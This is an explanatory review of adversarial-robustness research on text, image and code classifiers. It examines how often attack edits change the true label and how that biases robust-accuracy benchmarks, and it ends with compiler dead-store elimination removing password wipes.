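Morris and colleagues proposed that edits should count as preserving meaning only if raters agree, with an average score of at least 4 out of 5, that the meaning is unchanged. When they tested two attacks, TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. One TextFooler edit changed a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike".

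They then made TextFooler's filter much stricter, with a similarity threshold of 0.98 for the whole text and 0.9 for each word, and added a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate dropped from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Some of the lost attacks may have been valid, because a strict filter also rejects good edits. Hauser and colleagues point out that their own readers accepted many replacements that such thresholds would exclude.

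Those readers judged the substitutions more harshly overall. Hauser and colleagues showed them 100 replacements from each of four attacks, with a few words of context, and asked whether each replacement preserved the meaning. The average rating was at least "somewhat agree" for 24% of the replacements from TextFooler, 13% from PWWS, 7% from BERT-Attack and 3% from BAE.

An attack usually replaces several words, and they counted it as valid only if every replacement was acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words, their estimate of the share of valid attacks is

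p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + ...

If each word substitution has a 24% chance of preserving meaning, an attack that changes three words has only a 1.4% chance of doing so. Averaging over all attacks, the researchers concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

That figure depends on treating the replacements in a text as independent. Suppose that in a quarter of texts every replacement is valid, and in the rest none is. Then a quarter of all attacks are valid however many words they change, while the formula gives 1.6% for attacks with three changes. Hauser and colleagues recognise that the replacements are not independent, but they expect the true share of valid attacks to be even lower than their estimate, because people judge a sentence with several changes more severely. Having people rate whole texts would show what the true share is.

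Herel and colleagues asked five readers to judge whether pairs of texts had a similar meaning, with 100 pairs for each of several combinations of attack and dataset. On short film reviews, TextFooler changed the classifier's answer 96.4% of the time, but the rate fell to 41.5% when the readers also had to accept the new text as similar in meaning. On Yelp reviews, it fell from 90.5% to 7.2%. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that the meaning survived in 43% of successful attacks on the film reviews and 8% of those on Yelp.

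*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), also called AdvGLUE, applied 14 attack methods to standard language tests and used human annotators to filter the results. It found that around 90% of the resulting examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators as well. About 5,000 examples remained after filtering. According to the AdvGLUE project page, annotators agreed strongly on each of them.

None of these numbers measures how often labels change. "I highly urge it" is poor English and fails as a paraphrase, but no one would read it as a negative review. To measure label changes, researchers have to ask people to label the edited texts.

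### How often the label survives

Asthana and colleagues did this on the largest scale, training three kinds of classifier on six datasets. Three datasets covered sentiment in tweets about climate change, IMDB reviews, and short passages from film reviews (SST-2). The other three contained toxic and harmless comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, Twitter and news sites. They ran twelve attacks on texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly, and kept the 1,504,607 edited texts that changed the classifier's answer. In the toxicity datasets, they attacked only toxic comments, because abusers are more likely to want to hide an insult than to make a harmless remark look toxic.

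They then sampled up to 30 edited texts for each combination of attack, classifier and dataset, or 15 for the long IMDB reviews. Five workers rated each of the 5,581 texts from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strongly positive or strongly toxic. The original label still applied in 67.6% of cases. For sentiment, the rate ranged from 48.3% on the climate tweets to 52.4% on IMDB. For abuse, it was about 81% on all three datasets.

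About three quarters of the 1.5 million attacks in the collection were on sentiment datasets, but the sample was spread more evenly across the six datasets. Weighting each dataset's survival rate by its number of attacks in the collection lowers the overall rate to about 57%.

The scoring matters even more. Asthana and colleagues took the median of the five ratings and counted a positive label as preserved only if the median was above 3, and a negative one only if it was below 3. A median of exactly 3, meaning neutral, therefore counted as a changed label, except for climate tweets that were originally neutral. Under this rule, five workers choosing ratings at random would preserve a positive or negative label only 32% of the time, so a preservation rate of 50% is above chance.

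A neutral rating can mean that the edit removed the sentiment, that it made the text hard to read, or that the original text expressed little sentiment. Ratings of the unedited texts would help distinguish between these explanations, but Asthana and colleagues don't report any. Their results for individual attacks offer an indirect check, because some attacks only alter characters.

| Attack | Kind of edit | SST-2 | IMDB | Wikipedia comments |
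|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Misspells words | 58% | 80% | 84% |
| Pruthi | Misspells words | 61% | 50% | 78% |
| VIPER | Swaps in lookalike characters | 54% | 35% | 87% |
| TextFooler | Replaces words | 43% | 41% | 74% |
| BAE | Replaces words | 31% | 45% | 79% |

*Share of labels that survived, according to Asthana and colleagues*

DeepWordBug changed "amateurish" to "aateurish", which most readers would still recognise as criticism. Misspellings sometimes produce a new word, as when one attack turned "moron" into "moon", but they are unlikely to have reversed or removed the sentiment of four in ten SST-2 passages. Many of these passages would probably have received a neutral or mistaken rating even without the edit.

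If texts whose sentiment hasn't changed score about 60%, then TextFooler, at 43%, probably preserved around seven in ten labels on SST-2, and BAE, at 31%, about half. These are rough guesses, because each SST-2 figure in the table comes from at most 90 texts and could easily be off by ten points. The IMDB figures come from half as many texts.

Even after this correction, some attacks change many labels. BAE, which has no check on word vectors, changed "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole" to "satisfied with the movie as a whole", "never manages" to "still manages", and "rotten pulp" to "fresh pulp".

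Abuse labels may survive edits more often than sentiment labels because a toxic comment tends to contain more than one insult. One comment still called its readers fools with small brains or none after "moron" was changed to "moon". The scoring also makes the abuse figures look better than the sentiment figures. Every original comment was toxic, so if a worker tended to give high toxicity ratings, the label would be counted as preserved each time. There were no harmless comments to show whether a worker was doing this.

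### When people choose the words

Programs that substitute words may change a text's sentiment because they are crude, and a careful person might be able to fool a classifier without changing it. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021). They asked 43 people to replace individual words in IMDB reviews while preserving meaning and grammar, and showed them how each change affected the classifier. Other people then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews from 1 to 5.

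The participants changed the classifier's answer for 48.8% of the 170 reviews, and 58% of these successful edits kept the original sentiment. They therefore found valid word substitutions for roughly 28% of the reviews. The participants needed about 11 tries on average, while the programs needed hundreds or thousands.

Surprisingly, the programs preserved sentiment more often than the people did. Their rates were 93% for TextFooler, 86% for a version of GeneticAttack, and 82% for both BAE and SememePSO. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 41% and 45% that Asthana and colleagues found for TextFooler and BAE on the same kind of review.

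Some of the difference comes from how the studies treated neutral ratings. Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly 3, while the other study's rule would have counted them as changed. If those 80 were spread evenly over the texts, counting them as changed would lower TextFooler's rate only from 93% to about 87%. The small samples in the table may explain some of the rest.

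For long reviews, the higher figures seem more reliable. Mozes and colleagues also had people rate the unedited reviews, and their ratings matched the original labels closely, with a correlation of 0.89. A long review also gives readers plenty of evidence besides the changed words. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", but readers still gave the whole review the lowest possible sentiment rating. If that phrase had been the entire text, as it might be in SST-2, the label would have changed.

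### When the "fooled" classifier is right

All these rates for successful attacks share a bias, because an attack tries many edits and keeps one that changes the classifier's answer. An edit that changes the sentiment should also change a good classifier's answer, so the attack is especially likely to keep it.

Suppose that a share c of all candidate edits changes the true label. Let a be the chance that the classifier changes its answer after such an edit, and e the chance that it does so when the label is unchanged. Among the edits that change the classifier's answer, the share that also changed the true label is

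c·a / (c·a + (1 − c)·e).

If 5% of candidate edits change the label, with a = 0.9 and e = 0.05, then 49% of the attack's reported "successes" are correct answers by the classifier. With a better classifier, for which e is 0.01, the share rises to 83%. As classifiers improve, a larger share of the errors an attack reports can be correct answers.

Mozes and colleagues found that edits that changed the classifier's answer were less likely to preserve the original sentiment. Among edits made by people, 58% of those that changed the answer kept the sentiment, compared with 90% of those that did not. For BAE, the rates were 82% and 97%. Excluding texts rated neutral, the figures for human edits imply that about a quarter of the edited reviews had changed sentiment. The classifier changed its answer for roughly 80% of those, and for 38% of the reviews whose sentiment stayed the same.

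The classifier made many real mistakes, since it should not have changed its answer for any of that 38%. But in about two in five of the human attackers' successes, the sentiment had changed and the classifier had, in effect, detected the change. Robust accuracy counts these as errors because it scores every edited text against the original text's label.

The rates from Asthana and colleagues have the same bias because they include only successful attacks. They can help someone decide whether to trust a collection of such attacks, but they overstate how often an ordinary synonym swap changes a label. For example, a developer who swaps words at random to create more training data does not select the swaps that change a classifier's answer.

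### Paraphrases and translations

Rewriting a whole sentence avoids some of the problems of replacing single words, because a person or program can choose wording that fits the context and is less likely to confuse two senses of "recommend". But Herel and colleagues, reviewing earlier attacks, say that whole-sentence rewrites often have trouble preserving meaning.

An accurate paraphrase or translation can still change a text's tone, and therefore its sentiment label. For example, a translator who replaces a strong word of praise with the nearest ordinary word may report the reviewer's opinion fairly but change the review's label from positive to neutral.

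The attacks discussed above date from 2018 to 2020, and their failure rates don't apply to paraphrases by current language models, which write far more fluently than a program that picks from a list of 30 neighbours. But if a tester keeps only the paraphrases that change a classifier's answer, the share whose true label has changed still depends mainly on the ratio of c to e, not on the paraphraser's quality alone. Suppose the paraphraser changes 0.5% of labels, a tenth of the rate in the earlier example, and the classifier also makes a tenth as many errors. About 48% of the apparent successes would still have a new true label, almost the same as before.

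## When does a small change to an image give it a new label, and what do robust classifiers then do?

In many attacks on text, the edit changes the true label and the classifier rightly changes its answer. If the true label changes but the classifier keeps its old answer, the edited input is an invariance adversarial example. Researchers have studied these examples mostly in images, because they can limit the size of an edit exactly and people can quickly tell what a picture shows.

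### Different pictures with identical scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the concept in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* and called it an "invariance-based adversarial example". They studied neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of arithmetic to produce one score per class. An ordinary network discards information at each layer, which makes it hard to find out what it ignores, so they built one that discards nothing. It turns the numbers that make up an image into an equally long list, uses the first 1,000 entries as scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), and leaves the rest unused. Because no information is lost, the network can also run backwards, from a list to an image.

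They then took the scores from one photograph and the unused numbers from another, and ran the network backwards on the combination. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes. The network misclassified 29.5% of ordinary test photographs, which is within the range of 24.7% to 30.4% for four standard networks. A standard network failed in the same way under a similar attack that searched for a suitable image instead of computing one.

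Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the labels of the training images. Once a few features are enough, the loss does not encourage the network to use the others, even if people rely on them.

These networks had no defences, and the edits could be any size. Tramèr and colleagues point out that without a size limit the attack is trivial, since someone who starts with an 8 can swap in any ordinary digit that the classifier happens to misread as an 8. A defence has a more serious problem when an edit within its budget changes the true label, because it is designed to keep its answer constant under such edits.

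*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) discusses classifiers for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that round every pixel to black (0) or white (1) before classifying the image. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.4, a background pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a pixel in a stroke can fall from 1 to 0.6, but rounding undoes both changes, so the classifier is very robust. Yet people can see a stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, so an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by drawing the missing strokes in grey. Rounding erases those strokes, and the classifier still labels the image a 1.

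Testing for only one of the two failures can miss the other. In an artificial task, Jacobsen and colleagues had a classifier decide whether a point with 500 coordinates lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3. The classifier measured the point's distance from the centre but ignored ten of the coordinates. The usual kind of attack works only on points from the outer sphere. The attacker moves a point around that sphere until much of its distance comes from the ignored coordinates, and the classifier wrongly places it on the inner sphere. An invariance attack works only on points from the inner sphere. The attacker increases only the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier still places it on the inner one.

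### Redrawing a digit within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues write ε\*(x) for the size of the smallest edit that changes the true label of an image x. If a classifier labels x correctly and keeps that label for all edits up to a size larger than ε\*(x), it must mislabel the nearest image with a different true label. A smaller limit avoids this error, but the classifier may still mislabel the image after a larger edit that preserves the true label.

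No single budget avoids both problems, because pixel distance poorly reflects how much people see an image change. In one ImageNet photograph, an edit with an ℓ2 distance of 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure without this flaw would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

To find small edits that change a digit's label, they wrote a program that borrows strokes from other digits. The version for the ℓ0 distance, which counts changed pixels, works as follows:

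1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and collect all the training images of other digits.
2. Make many copies of these, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted or resized, and find the copy that differs least from the 8. This might be a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Copy different combinations of clusters onto the 8, and use a model trained to generate digits to judge which result is most plausible as a 3.

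The last step matters because many of the differences are superficial. To turn this 8 into a 3, the program has to erase the strokes that close the loops on the left, but it doesn't have to match the thickness of the other digit's lines. Selecting clusters roughly halved the number of changed pixels. Successful edits changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

The simpler ℓ∞ version moves the value of every pixel in the original towards that of the corresponding pixel in the other digit, as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand in a program that enforced the budget.

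Forty people then labelled the images. Each saw 100 digits, half of them unedited, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges gave the image the same new label. All the judges agreed on 98 of the 100 unedited digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two, so disagreement about the originals can't explain the results.

| Type of edit | Share of images given a new label |
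|---|---|
| ℓ0, by program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

*Results of the human study by Tramèr and colleagues*

The difference between 37% and 88% shows that the program missed many possible edits. Even 88% is a lower limit on the share of digits whose label an editor could change within that budget, because a more skilful one might succeed with some of the rest.

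### What the classifiers answered

An undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the digits that the ℓ0 attack had successfully relabelled. All five defended classifiers agreed with people less often. The table compares this agreement with robust accuracy, which was measured using a different attack that could change up to 25 pixels and scored against the label inherited from the original image.

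| Classifier | Robust accuracy, 25 pixels | Agreement with people on relabelled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 0% | 56% |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels | 63% | 47% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 38% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 40% | 27% |

Defended classifiers generally became more robust to ℓ0 attacks but agreed less with people. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget was an exception, because it gave no robustness to ℓ0 attacks yet lowered agreement with people from 80% to 56%. A classifier can thus become insensitive to real changes in a digit without becoming robust to the edits the test allows.

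The contrast was sharpest for ℓ∞ edits of up to 0.4. Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% at this budget, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled digits, while the undefended network agreed on 51%. At a budget of 0.3, Binary-ABS agreed on 0% and the undefended network on 33%. These percentages come from few images. At 0.3, people relabelled only 21 of the 100 digits, so 33% is seven images.

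Tramèr and colleagues then trained a series of networks on the same task with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed less with people on relabelled digits, and even a budget of 0.1 made a network worse than the undefended one. The robustness gained from training fell sharply beyond the training budget. A network trained at 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 92% at that budget but only 7% at 0.4. The added vulnerability to relabelled digits extended further, and a network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable to them at 0.3, where it had gained almost no robustness.

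### What a certificate guarantees

Attacks can miss a classifier's mistakes, so one might hope that a mathematical proof would settle the matter. The certified digit classifier described earlier, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, shows why it does not. For each test image x with label y that its certificate covers (87% of them), the proof shows that

f(x′) = y for every x′ whose ℓ∞ distance from x is at most 0.4.

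This is true of the classifier f, but it does not establish O(x′), the label that people would give the edited image. The classifier is correct on every x′ only if O(x′) = y for each one, and nobody had proved that.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the classifier on all 100 digits that their program had edited within this budget. Its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63% of the time (the paper also gives this figure as 60%). On the hand-edited digits, the classifier agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

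A classifier that never changed its answer would get about the same scores, since it would be wrong about the 37% of digits whose correct label changed under the program's edits and the 88% whose label changed under the researcher's. If an edit within the budget changes the correct label of a certified image, the certificate guarantees a mistake, because it proves that the classifier will still return the old label.

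These figures give a rough limit on the classifier's robust accuracy. If 88% of all test digits can be relabelled within 0.4, as in the hand-edited sample, then at least 87% + 88% − 100% = 75% are both certified and open to relabelling. Each of these digits has an edited version that the classifier is certain to get wrong, so its robust accuracy, scored against the edited image's true label, could be at most 25%.

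A perfect classifier would change its answer whenever people did, so for 88% of the digits an attacker could find an edit that made its answer differ from the inherited label. Its robust accuracy, the usual measure, would be at most 12%. A score of 87% at this budget is therefore evidence against a classifier, because no classifier that agrees with people could reach it. The 88% estimate comes from a small sample edited by one person, but the conclusion holds unless that estimate is far too high.

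### Features that are too robust

Such a classifier does well on ordinary digits, though we might expect it to confuse real 3s and 8s if it ignores the strokes that distinguish them.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how people collect data. The digits in MNIST are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. The dataset leaves out many images that people could easily label, including most of the edited ones, so a classifier can mislabel them without losing any test accuracy.

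The classifier still needs some way to recognise new test digits, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the data must contain "overly-robust features". These features predict the label in this dataset and survive large edits, but they don't determine whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than one half. In MNIST, this number is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and ℓ∞ edits of up to 0.4 barely affect it. But people don't use it to recognise an 8, and it is probably a weak clue to handwritten 8s in general.

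They also built a small mathematical model of the idea. Each input has two important features. The first, x₁, is either +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true label. The second, x₂, is either +1 or −1. In the world at large, x₂ is almost unrelated to the label and its sign matches it, say, 50.5% of the time. Cleaning the data removes unusual examples, and x₂ might then match the label 95.5% of the time.

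Now suppose an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.99. This is not enough to change the sign of x₂, so a classifier that uses only x₂ has a robust accuracy of about 95%. A classifier that uses x₁ is right on nearly every unedited input, but an attacker can change the sign of x₁ with an edit larger than 0.5, which also changes the true label. Training for robustness at 0.99 therefore favours x₂, even though x₂ has nothing to do with what the label means.

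A developer who knows that x₂ is irrelevant can vary it at random during training, so that it no longer predicts anything. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar with digits, rotating and shifting them slightly before adding the ℓ∞ edits. High robust accuracy at large budgets became harder to achieve, as one would hope if that accuracy had depended on accidental regularities in the data. The networks also agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still agreed with them less often than the undefended network did.

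### Training against both failures

Another approach is to add relabelled images to the training set. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They used the program by Tramèr and colleagues to make 500 edited digits and asked ten people to label them. They then trained networks on these digits, with either the label most people chose or the inherited label, and tested the networks on the earlier study's hand-edited digits.

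| Training | Unedited digits | Usual attack, ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | Hand-edited digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then edited digits with inherited labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then edited digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at once, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

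*Accuracy of the networks trained by Rauter and colleagues*

When the researchers trained the ordinary network further on the 500 digits with inherited labels, its accuracy on unedited digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With human labels, it fell only to 95.0%.

When the network was trained on the edited digits after adversarial training, it lost much of the robustness it had gained. Training on edited digits and adversarial examples together gave a better compromise.

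Whether this compromise is worthwhile depends on the attacks a developer expects. If a share ψ of them are invariance attacks, the combined accuracy is

ψ × (accuracy on hand-edited digits) + (1 − ψ) × (accuracy under the usual attack).

Joint training gives the highest value when ψ is between 0.43 and 0.90. Below that range, plain adversarial training does better, and above it, the undefended network does. A developer who expects mostly the usual attacks would therefore have no reason to switch from plain adversarial training to joint training.

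Joint training recovered part of the accuracy that adversarial training had lost on hand-edited digits, but none of the trained networks in the table beat the undefended network's 80%. The experiment covered one small network and 500 extra images, and the scores fluctuated a lot during training. After 923 rounds the jointly trained network briefly reached 87% and 76%, so a larger or more stable version might do better.

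### Photographs at the standard budget

The digit experiments allowed very large edits. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 is about thirteen times the 8/255 that RobustBench allows for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no one had trained classifiers to withstand such large edits on any other images. For photographs, they could only point to warning signs, such as an earlier finding that edits of 25/255 reliably fool people on CIFAR-10.

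Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the standard budget itself to find out why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had barely passed 70% after years of work. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves levelled off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

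They then looked for the source of the missing 10%. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, so the attacks made it misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can also interpret images, classified the edited versions of these images. The human raters also rated their confidence as high or low.

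An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the images, 1,902 were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, the network and most of the human raters agreed on a label other than the original. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images "deceptive" because they clearly show an object of another class. In the remaining invalid images, no object was clear.

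As in many attacks on text, the network had noticed a real change in the deceptive images, but robust accuracy marked it wrong.

On average, the human raters gave the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 images. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also have been right about the 7,371 edited images that the network classified correctly. This gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46%, close to the level where the curves flatten. The agreement is suggestive but could partly be a coincidence, because the curves extend far beyond any trained network.

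Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273) and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points, and most of the images the network misclassified still matched their labels. Invalid images therefore explain why nobody can reach 100% on this test, but not why the network does so much worse than people.

The count of 727 is uncertain. Only three people rated the images, and all of them belonged to the team. Some of the photographs were also unclear before the attack, and some of these may be among the 727. The raters' accuracy was about 25% lower on the edited images than on the originals, which implies that they misclassified between 11% and 15% of the originals.

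The raters also checked only the network's apparent failures, which can raise a classifier's score but never lower it. They never saw the 7,371 images that the network got right, and some of these may have lost their original label while the network kept its answer, as happened with the digits. If 5% of the 7,371 were invalid, removing them too would lower the network's score from 79.49% to about 78.6%.

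However, the attack was designed to fool the network, not people. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their estimate doesn't show how people would do if someone attacked them directly. An editor who tried to change what people see, as the researcher with the digits did, might succeed with far more than 7% of the photographs.

### Larger photographs

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tried this with photographs of animals at ImageNet's usual size. They used neural networks to design edits with an ℓ2 distance of up to 30. Random noise of that size doesn't affect what people see. Participants looked at each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine classes, such as dog, bird or crab.

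Edits designed by an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. With edits from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When the researchers chose the new class in advance, participants picked it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the chosen class did not have this effect at the same distance from the original image.

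The 60% is better evidence of a new label than the 90%. Participants had to choose one of the nine classes even if they saw no clear animal, so a changed answer may mean only that the edit made the picture confusing. The short viewing time seems to matter less, since the results were similar for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

The results from Gaziv and colleagues show that stable human labels under random noise are poor evidence that a budget is safe, because an attacker doesn't choose edits at random. They don't show that the ImageNet benchmark contains many invalid images, because the edits were much larger than those in the usual ImageNet test. Bunzel lists that test with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Changing every colour value by that amount gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6, a fifth of what Gaziv and colleagues allowed.

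They also help to explain the deceptive images in CIFAR-10. An attack can fool an undefended network with a pattern that means nothing to people. Most such patterns don't fool a robust network, so the attack has to produce something that looks more like a real object. Better defences may therefore lead to more invalid images, much as better text classifiers raise the share of "successful" attacks that have changed the correct label.

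This seems to conflict with the digit experiments, where robust networks agreed with people less. Other work on photographs also suggests closer agreement. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people sorted images designed to leave a network's response unchanged, and recognised them more often when the network had been adversarially trained.

The size of the budget probably accounts for much of the difference. Training at a budget that rarely changes the label teaches a network to ignore meaningless patterns, while training at a larger one also teaches it to ignore meaningful strokes. Gaziv and colleagues found some support for this, as networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 produced edits that affected people more strongly than networks trained with a budget of 1 or 10 did. But the budget's size can't be the whole explanation, because on digits even a training budget of 0.1 reduced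 agreement with people.

### Benchmarks in 2026

The network by Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 in 2026. Bunzel names a modified version, MeanSparse, as the most robust because it has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%. However, RobustBench also lists the result of a stronger attack, which lowers MeanSparse's score to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%.

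Newer training methods have improved smaller networks without setting a new record. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, reports an increase from 67.31% to 67.86% for a network of a widely used size.

The leaderboard still includes the invalid images, despite the proposal to remove them. Its figure of 73.71% is the score on all 10,000 images, and leaving out the 727 invalid ones raises it to 79.49%. Bunzel's comparison of 186 networks uses the leaderboard's scores unchanged, so it also counts invalid images as errors.

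Deleting 727 files from the test set would not reliably remove the invalid images, because AutoAttack edits images differently for each network. An image that became invalid in an attack on one network may remain clear in an attack on another. A fair comparison would need people to check the edited images for every network on the list, including the images that the network classified correctly.

Researchers do make such checks in other kinds of test. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) uses 1,574 pairs of original and altered CIFAR-10 images that people had labelled as "car" or "not car", and counts an altered image as invalid if its human label differs from the original's. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a method for having people evaluate attacks with no fixed pixel budget. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet used the established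 methods for measuring human perception to test the large edits that leave a classifier's answer unchanged.

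## Does a program rewrite that keeps behaviour also keep the security label?

Programs offer the cleanest test of the invariance assumption because "same meaning" can be defined exactly for them, as producing the same output for every input. The label in this section is whether code contains a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker can exploit.

Researchers who train classifiers to find vulnerabilities commonly assume that any equivalent rewrite keeps vulnerable code vulnerable and safe code safe. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, build this assumption into their definition by calling a transformation "semantic preserving" for a dataset if it leaves the vulnerability label of every code snippet in the dataset unchanged. The definition doesn't establish which rewriting tools satisfy it. A tool may fail because it changes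 what the program does, or because it makes the program less secure without changing what it does.

### Rewriting tools that change behaviour

While trying to improve vulnerability detectors, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, discovered how unreliable tools meant to preserve a program's behaviour can be. They wanted detectors to vote over several equivalent versions of each function, so they looked for tools that produce such versions. They found 28 publications that had used 94 transformations, all supposed to preserve semantics.

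Nineteen of the publications shared their code, and four of those, including Risse and Böhme's, offered several transformations for C and C++. This gave Hort and colleagues 39 transformations to implement. They applied each one to functions from Devign, a collection of 27,318 C and C++ functions labelled as vulnerable or not, and read up to 20 of the results. They found that 23 of the 39 changed the code's semantics.

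If a function declared a loop counter i at the top and used it in two loops, one tool moved the declaration into the first loop, which left i undeclared in the second. A compiler would reject the result, but a classifier that only reads the source text would accept it. Another tool renamed variables without allowing for assembly code embedded in C functions.

A single faulty output was enough to exclude a transformation, so 23 of 39 is a count of faulty tools, not of faulty outputs. If a tool gets a share p of its outputs wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among 20 is

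1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

A tool that fails on one function in twenty has a 64% chance of failing the check, so many of the 23 that failed may work on the great majority of functions. Such a tool also has a 36% chance of passing, so some of the 16 accepted transformations may have faults too, as Hort and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the tools failed because their designers had used other datasets and had not met some of the unusual code in Devign.

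The study didn't measure how many security labels changed. Renaming a variable in a way that breaks a function might leave its vulnerability in place, remove it or add a new one, and code that doesn't compile has no clear label.

### A password that stays in memory

Better tools would fix these faults, but they wouldn't help when a rewrite preserves behaviour and still weakens security. The best-studied examples come from compilers, which rewrite a program to make it faster as they translate it. Consider this function:

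```c
int log_in(void) {
    char password[64];
    read_password(password, sizeof password);
    int ok = password_matches(password);
    memset(password, 0, sizeof password);
    return ok;
}
```

It reads a password into 64 bytes of memory and checks it. The call to memset then wipes the password by overwriting all 64 bytes with zeros, and the function returns the result of the check. An optimising compiler may treat the wipe as follows:

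1. The array "password" belongs to this function, so the rest of the program has no valid way to use it after the function returns.
2. Nothing between the wipe and the return reads the array.
3. The zeros therefore can't affect any result, which makes the wipe a "dead store".
4. Deleting it saves time, so the compiler leaves it out.

The function still returns the right answer for every password, but the password now stays in memory until something else overwrites it. An attacker could read it by exploiting another flaw that exposes the program's memory, or by obtaining a memory dump (a saved copy of that memory).

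*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) calls it a "correctness-security gap" when an optimisation preserves what a program does but breaks a security guarantee in its source code. Researchers have formally proved that removing dead stores is correct, and GCC, a widely used compiler, does it by default when optimisation is on. The proofs are sound, but they describe an idealised machine on which a function's variables disappear when it returns, whereas on a real machine their bytes remain in memory.

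Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, searched eleven well-known security projects for memory wipes that were removed during compilation. They modified the Clang compiler to report each write it removed because nothing read the memory afterwards, then picked out the wipes by hand.

| Wiping in the project | Projects |
|---|---|
| Reliable method, used consistently | Bitcoin, OpenSSH, OpenSSL |
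| Reliable method, but not used everywhere | Tarsnap, Libgcrypt, Crypto++, Tor |
| Method that a compiler can defeat | NSS, OpenVPN, Kerberos, Libsodium |

Across the eleven projects, the compiler removed 51 wipes, including 32 meant to erase data that Yang and colleagues considered sensitive. Eight of those were in OpenVPN, a program for private network connections, and removing one of them left a session key in memory. Libsodium lost no wipes because its developers didn't use the build option that would have defeated its wiping method.

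None of these losses is enough by itself to allow an attack, since the attacker also needs a way to read the memory. A wipe is a second line of defence, so the right label for a function that has lost its wipe depends on which attackers the label is meant to cover.

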